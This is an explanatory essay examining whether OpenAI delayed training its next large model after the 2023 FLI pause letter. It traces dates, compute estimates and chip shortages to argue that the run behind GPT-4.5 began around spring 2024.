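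The six-month period Altman had given in his Senate testimony had three days left. By then OpenAI clearly planned to train GPT-5 at some point, which the testimony had not ruled out. Altman said the model would need more data from the public internet and companies' private collections. OpenAI had recently asked organisations for large datasets not easily found online, especially long-form writing and conversations. At the developer conference the week before, Altman had said OpenAI still had "a lot" to figure out first. It needed to solve difficult scientific problems and get more computing power, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Altman says today's AI will be "quaint" by next year* (2023).

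### The announcement of 28 May 2024

Half a year later, OpenAI (2024) announced that it "has recently begun training its next frontier model". It expected the resulting systems to take it to "the next level of capabilities on our path to AGI".

The announcement was mainly about a new Safety and Security Committee, led by Altman and three other directors. Two weeks earlier, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly ran OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, had left the company. The committee's first task was to evaluate and develop OpenAI's safeguards over the 90 days to 26 August, then make recommendations to the full board. Altman had told the Senate a year earlier that models should have to pass safety standards before training. OpenAI may have applied some standard of its own to this run, but it started training before the committee's review began.

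OpenAI gave no start date. Since training had already begun by 28 May, the intervals below are upper limits on how long OpenAI waited:

| Starting point | Date | Days to the announcement | Approximate months |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's letter | 22 March 2023 | 433 | 14 |
| Altman's remark at MIT | 13 April 2023 | 411 | 13½ |
| Altman's Senate testimony | 16 May 2023 | 378 | 12½ |
| Financial Times interview | 13 November 2023 | 197 | 6½ |

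"Recently" suggests that training began in April or May 2024. But even if OpenAI began the run the day after the Financial Times interview, the six-month pause FLI had asked for would have ended more than seven weeks earlier.

### Planning in 2023, training in 2024

In April 2025 OpenAI staff who had built GPT-4.5, a model released that February, discussed the work in a recording called "Pre-Training GPT-4.5". Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* is a machine-made summary with quotations. It garbles the name of one speaker, OpenAI's chief system architect Amin Tootoonchian, so its exact wording is not fully reliable. But the dates in it are simple. One quotation has the team starting the project "basically two years ago or so", and another has them working on it for about a year before the run. That gives a rough timeline:

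- April 2025 minus two years is about April 2023, when the project began.
- April 2023 plus one year is about April 2024, when the main run began.

The second date fits OpenAI's announcement well. The first date falls within weeks of the letter and of Altman's remark at MIT, so OpenAI was probably starting to plan its next very large model around the time he said it wouldn't train GPT-5 "for some time". Both dates could easily be off by a few months. If the speaker was counting back from GPT-4.5's release rather than from the recording, the project began in February 2023, before the letter.

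The staff knew at the outset that "a big new cluster" of computers was coming, and they then had to design a model and a computing system that would work together at that scale. This collaboration began six to nine months before the run, which, with an April start, means between July and October 2023. In *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated quotations from the same recording, Tootoonchian explains that OpenAI couldn't have trained the model on the software it had used for GPT-4. No single cluster had enough computing power, so the engineers had to spread the run across several.

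The team still launched the run with many problems unsolved. New hardware fails most often early in its life, and at one point the team's status tracker showed the run finishing two years later. One bug in a simple summation function in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, had caused several problems that looked unrelated. According to Deciphr AI, the project took almost all of OpenAI's effort, so it makes sense that the company would want a year to prepare.

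The preparation also included "a number of very large de-risking runs", meaning trial runs to find problems before the main one. The first half of the preparation year coincided with FLI's six months, so these trials could have broken FLI's terms even though the main run came later. The team was aiming for a tenfold jump from GPT-4, so a trial at a tenth of the full scale would have used roughly as much compute as GPT-4, and with better methods it could have produced a more capable model.

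The recording doesn't establish whether OpenAI ran a trial that large during those months, and there are reasons to doubt that it did. The models OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4's performance were trained with at most a thousandth of its compute, and a developer would normally save the largest trials until shortly before the main run. OpenAI was also short of chips in 2023. Still, "very large" is a relative term, and a company that had promised a verifiable pause would have had to disclose these runs.

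### Which model was it?

OpenAI did not name the model it had begun training in May 2024. GPT-4.5, released on 27 February 2025, is by far the best candidate. Its main training run was at the right time, according to the staff's timeline, and it was OpenAI's largest model. The nine months between the announcement and the release also seem a reasonable time to finish pre-training, do post-training and test the model.

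The next frontier model OpenAI mentioned was more likely GPT-4.5 than the reasoning models o1 and o3, which it presented in September and December 2024. The advance in o1 and o3 came mainly from post-training, so they probably didn't need a big new pre-training run.

OpenAI's technical paper for GPT-4.5 initially called it "not a frontier model", but the company deleted the line within hours (Fortune, 2025). By then o1 and o3 had overtaken GPT-4.5 on many difficult tasks, so the line may have described only where the model stood at release. When training began, OpenAI could still have expected it to be at the frontier.

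OpenAI may also have stopped and restarted training between May 2024 and the finished model. In *GPT 4.5 Is Now Live and Scaling Isn’t Dead*, Kantrowitz (2025) asked Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, about reports that the company had done this with GPT-4.5. Chen replied that OpenAI often stops its runs to analyse them and then restarts, and had done so with GPT-4 too.

### Why the name GPT-5 misleads

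OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 in August 2025, but it is almost certainly not the model Altman had in mind in 2023. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas every earlier GPT had taken more than its predecessor.

The difference came from post-training. Until then, developers had typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024 they found ways of training models to reason that made extra post-training far more useful. Epoch AI illustrates the saving with rough costs. A model like GPT-4.5 might take $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give similar overall performance after only $20 million of pre-training:

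(200 + 2) ÷ (20 + 2) ≈ 9

The final training would cost about a ninth as much, though the experiments to develop the methods would add to that. OpenAI put its effort into post-training a smaller model, and in February 2025 Altman described GPT-5 as a system that would combine much of the company's technology, including o3. He couldn't have been ruling out a model in spring 2023 that depended on methods from 2024.

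He presumably had in mind a much larger GPT-4. A speaker quoted in *GPT 4.5* recalled that each whole number in the series stood for a 100-fold increase, so half a number would be a 10-fold increase (10 × 10 = 100). If GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a model half a step up would use 2 × 10^26 and a full GPT-5 would use 2 × 10^27. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives a similar figure, 10^27, for a GPT-5 that had followed the trend. Mark Chen said the company chose the name GPT-4.5 because the model matched the half step. He counted gains in efficiency as well as compute, though, so raw compute may have increased less than tenfold.

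Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably also an attempt at GPT-5. Its analyst Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI probably saw the model as a "big disaster" because it was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. If so, OpenAI would have had a good reason to save the GPT-5 name for a better model. Chen's explanation fits the numbers, and both explanations could be true.

The project Altman was talking about in 2023 most likely became GPT-4.5, with its main run starting in spring 2024, although the names suggest that OpenAI put off the model he had ruled out until after GPT-4.5. Under a strict reading of the numbering convention, a tenfold jump was not a full GPT-5, so his denials might not have covered one. But Altman was still describing the successor to GPT-4 as untrained in the Financial Times interview, which suggests that OpenAI had not started such a run under another name.

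### Why OpenAI waited

The letter can't be the reason OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 when the letter came out. On 29 March 2023, the day the press reported the letter, OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told Wired that the company was not training the model, according to Thompson's (2024) chronology. OpenAI is unlikely to have stopped a huge run within hours of the news. At most, the letter might have persuaded the company to postpone a run it had planned for later.

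One rumour would support that. On 27 March, Siqi Chen, founder of the startup Runway, posted that GPT-5 was due to finish training in December 2023. A run of this size takes months, so OpenAI would have had to start it by about the summer, and it didn't. But Chen did not name a source, and the same post said OpenAI expected the model to achieve AGI. A summer run also seems implausible given the GPT-4.5 team's account, in which preparations had barely begun by then.

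OpenAI also had good reason to tell the Senate that it had postponed a training run in response to public concern, whether or not it was true. Altman instead criticised the idea of a fixed six-month pause. The letter may have influenced some private discussion at OpenAI, but there is very little public evidence that it did.

Safety concerns are a little more plausible as a cause. In June 2023 Altman had mentioned audits among the things OpenAI needed to do before GPT-5, and in November he said that predicting a model's abilities was important for safety. But he described better prediction as a goal and didn't make it a condition for training. He had also testified that OpenAI saw nothing dangerous enough in the next run to delay it. OpenAI then started training before its new safety committee had done any work, which also suggests that safety concerns didn't determine the timing.

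Hardware supply is a much better supported explanation for the timing. Altman told the Financial Times that Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $40,000 each, had been in "a brutal crunch" all year. OpenAI had received some and expected more soon, and he thought 2024 would be better. This is what one would expect if the main run was waiting for a new cluster. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on Microsoft's Azure supercomputers, according to its *Introducing GPT-4.5*, so it didn't fully control the timing either.

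The shortage was already severe in the spring of 2023. Around the beginning of June, the software company Humanloop published notes from a discussion with Altman, and Thompson has kept a copy. According to the notes, OpenAI was extremely short of GPUs, which was delaying many of its short-term plans, mostly for products. The company couldn't offer GPT-4's longer context window to more customers, and it had to ration fine-tuning and private copies of its models, for which a customer had to commit $100,000 up front. It had put off wider access to image features until 2024, when it would have more chips. The notes don't directly link the shortage to a delay in GPT-5, but a company that can't meet its existing customers' demand will struggle to spare tens of thousands of chips for months of training.

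The Humanloop notes also make it less likely that OpenAI held off because it had stopped seeing benefits from scale, which was a reasonable suspicion after Altman's comments about the end of giant models. According to the notes, OpenAI's internal data showed that models still improved as they got larger, and the company expected to keep making them bigger, perhaps doubling or tripling their size each year. So OpenAI still had good reason to build a larger model, but it needed the machines, data and engineering to do it.

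Research on reasoning may have caused further delay. Mark Chen told Kantrowitz that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 was somewhat longer because OpenAI had "largely focused on developing the reasoning paradigm as well". That is slightly hard to reconcile with the claim that GPT-4.5 took almost all of OpenAI's effort, but the two statements could easily be about different months.

The gap was in any case unremarkable by OpenAI's own standards. These are the intervals between releases, using Thompson's dates:

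| Releases | Interval |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) to GPT-3.5 (January 2022) | 20 months |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 33 months |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 23 months |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 29 months |

GPT-4.5 took three months longer than the previous half step, and GPT-5 took four months less than the previous full step. (GPT-3.5's date is somewhat arbitrary, because OpenAI later gave that name to an existing model.) Release dates are only a rough guide to when training began, but the table shows no unusual delay that the letter could explain. Epoch AI mentions that many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A release only eight months after GPT-4 was never very realistic if the new model was to be 100 times larger.

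### What others concluded

Most verdicts at the time were about the industry as a whole. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged that FLI had lost the battle for a pause, but might be winning a longer fight to persuade the world to slow AI down. It pointed out that the letter had made it more normal to express deep fears about AI, and that voters kept telling pollsters they were worried. Albergotti (2023) wrote in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* that companies and consumers had only sped up their adoption of AI since March, but the letter's terms didn't rule out wider adoption.

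FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told The Guardian (2023) that technology executives had not halted their work because competition had locked them in a "race to the bottom". He also said he had never expected the letter to stop companies working towards models more powerful than GPT-4. Tegmark was right that OpenAI was working towards such a model in September 2023. It was several months into preparing GPT-4.5, but the main training run was probably still about seven months away. Competition explains well why no lab made a public commitment, but it explains OpenAI's timetable poorly, because a company that was racing and had the chips would have started sooner.

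The letter came up again in 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. Robertson (2026) reported from the courtroom that OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt questioned Musk about having signed the letter at around the time he was setting up his own AI company, xAI. The exchange is relevant to Musk's motives, but not to when OpenAI trained its models. In May the jury took less than two hours to side with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict does not bear on whether the company paused, because OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk knew about and supported its plans for a for-profit arm and had sued too late.
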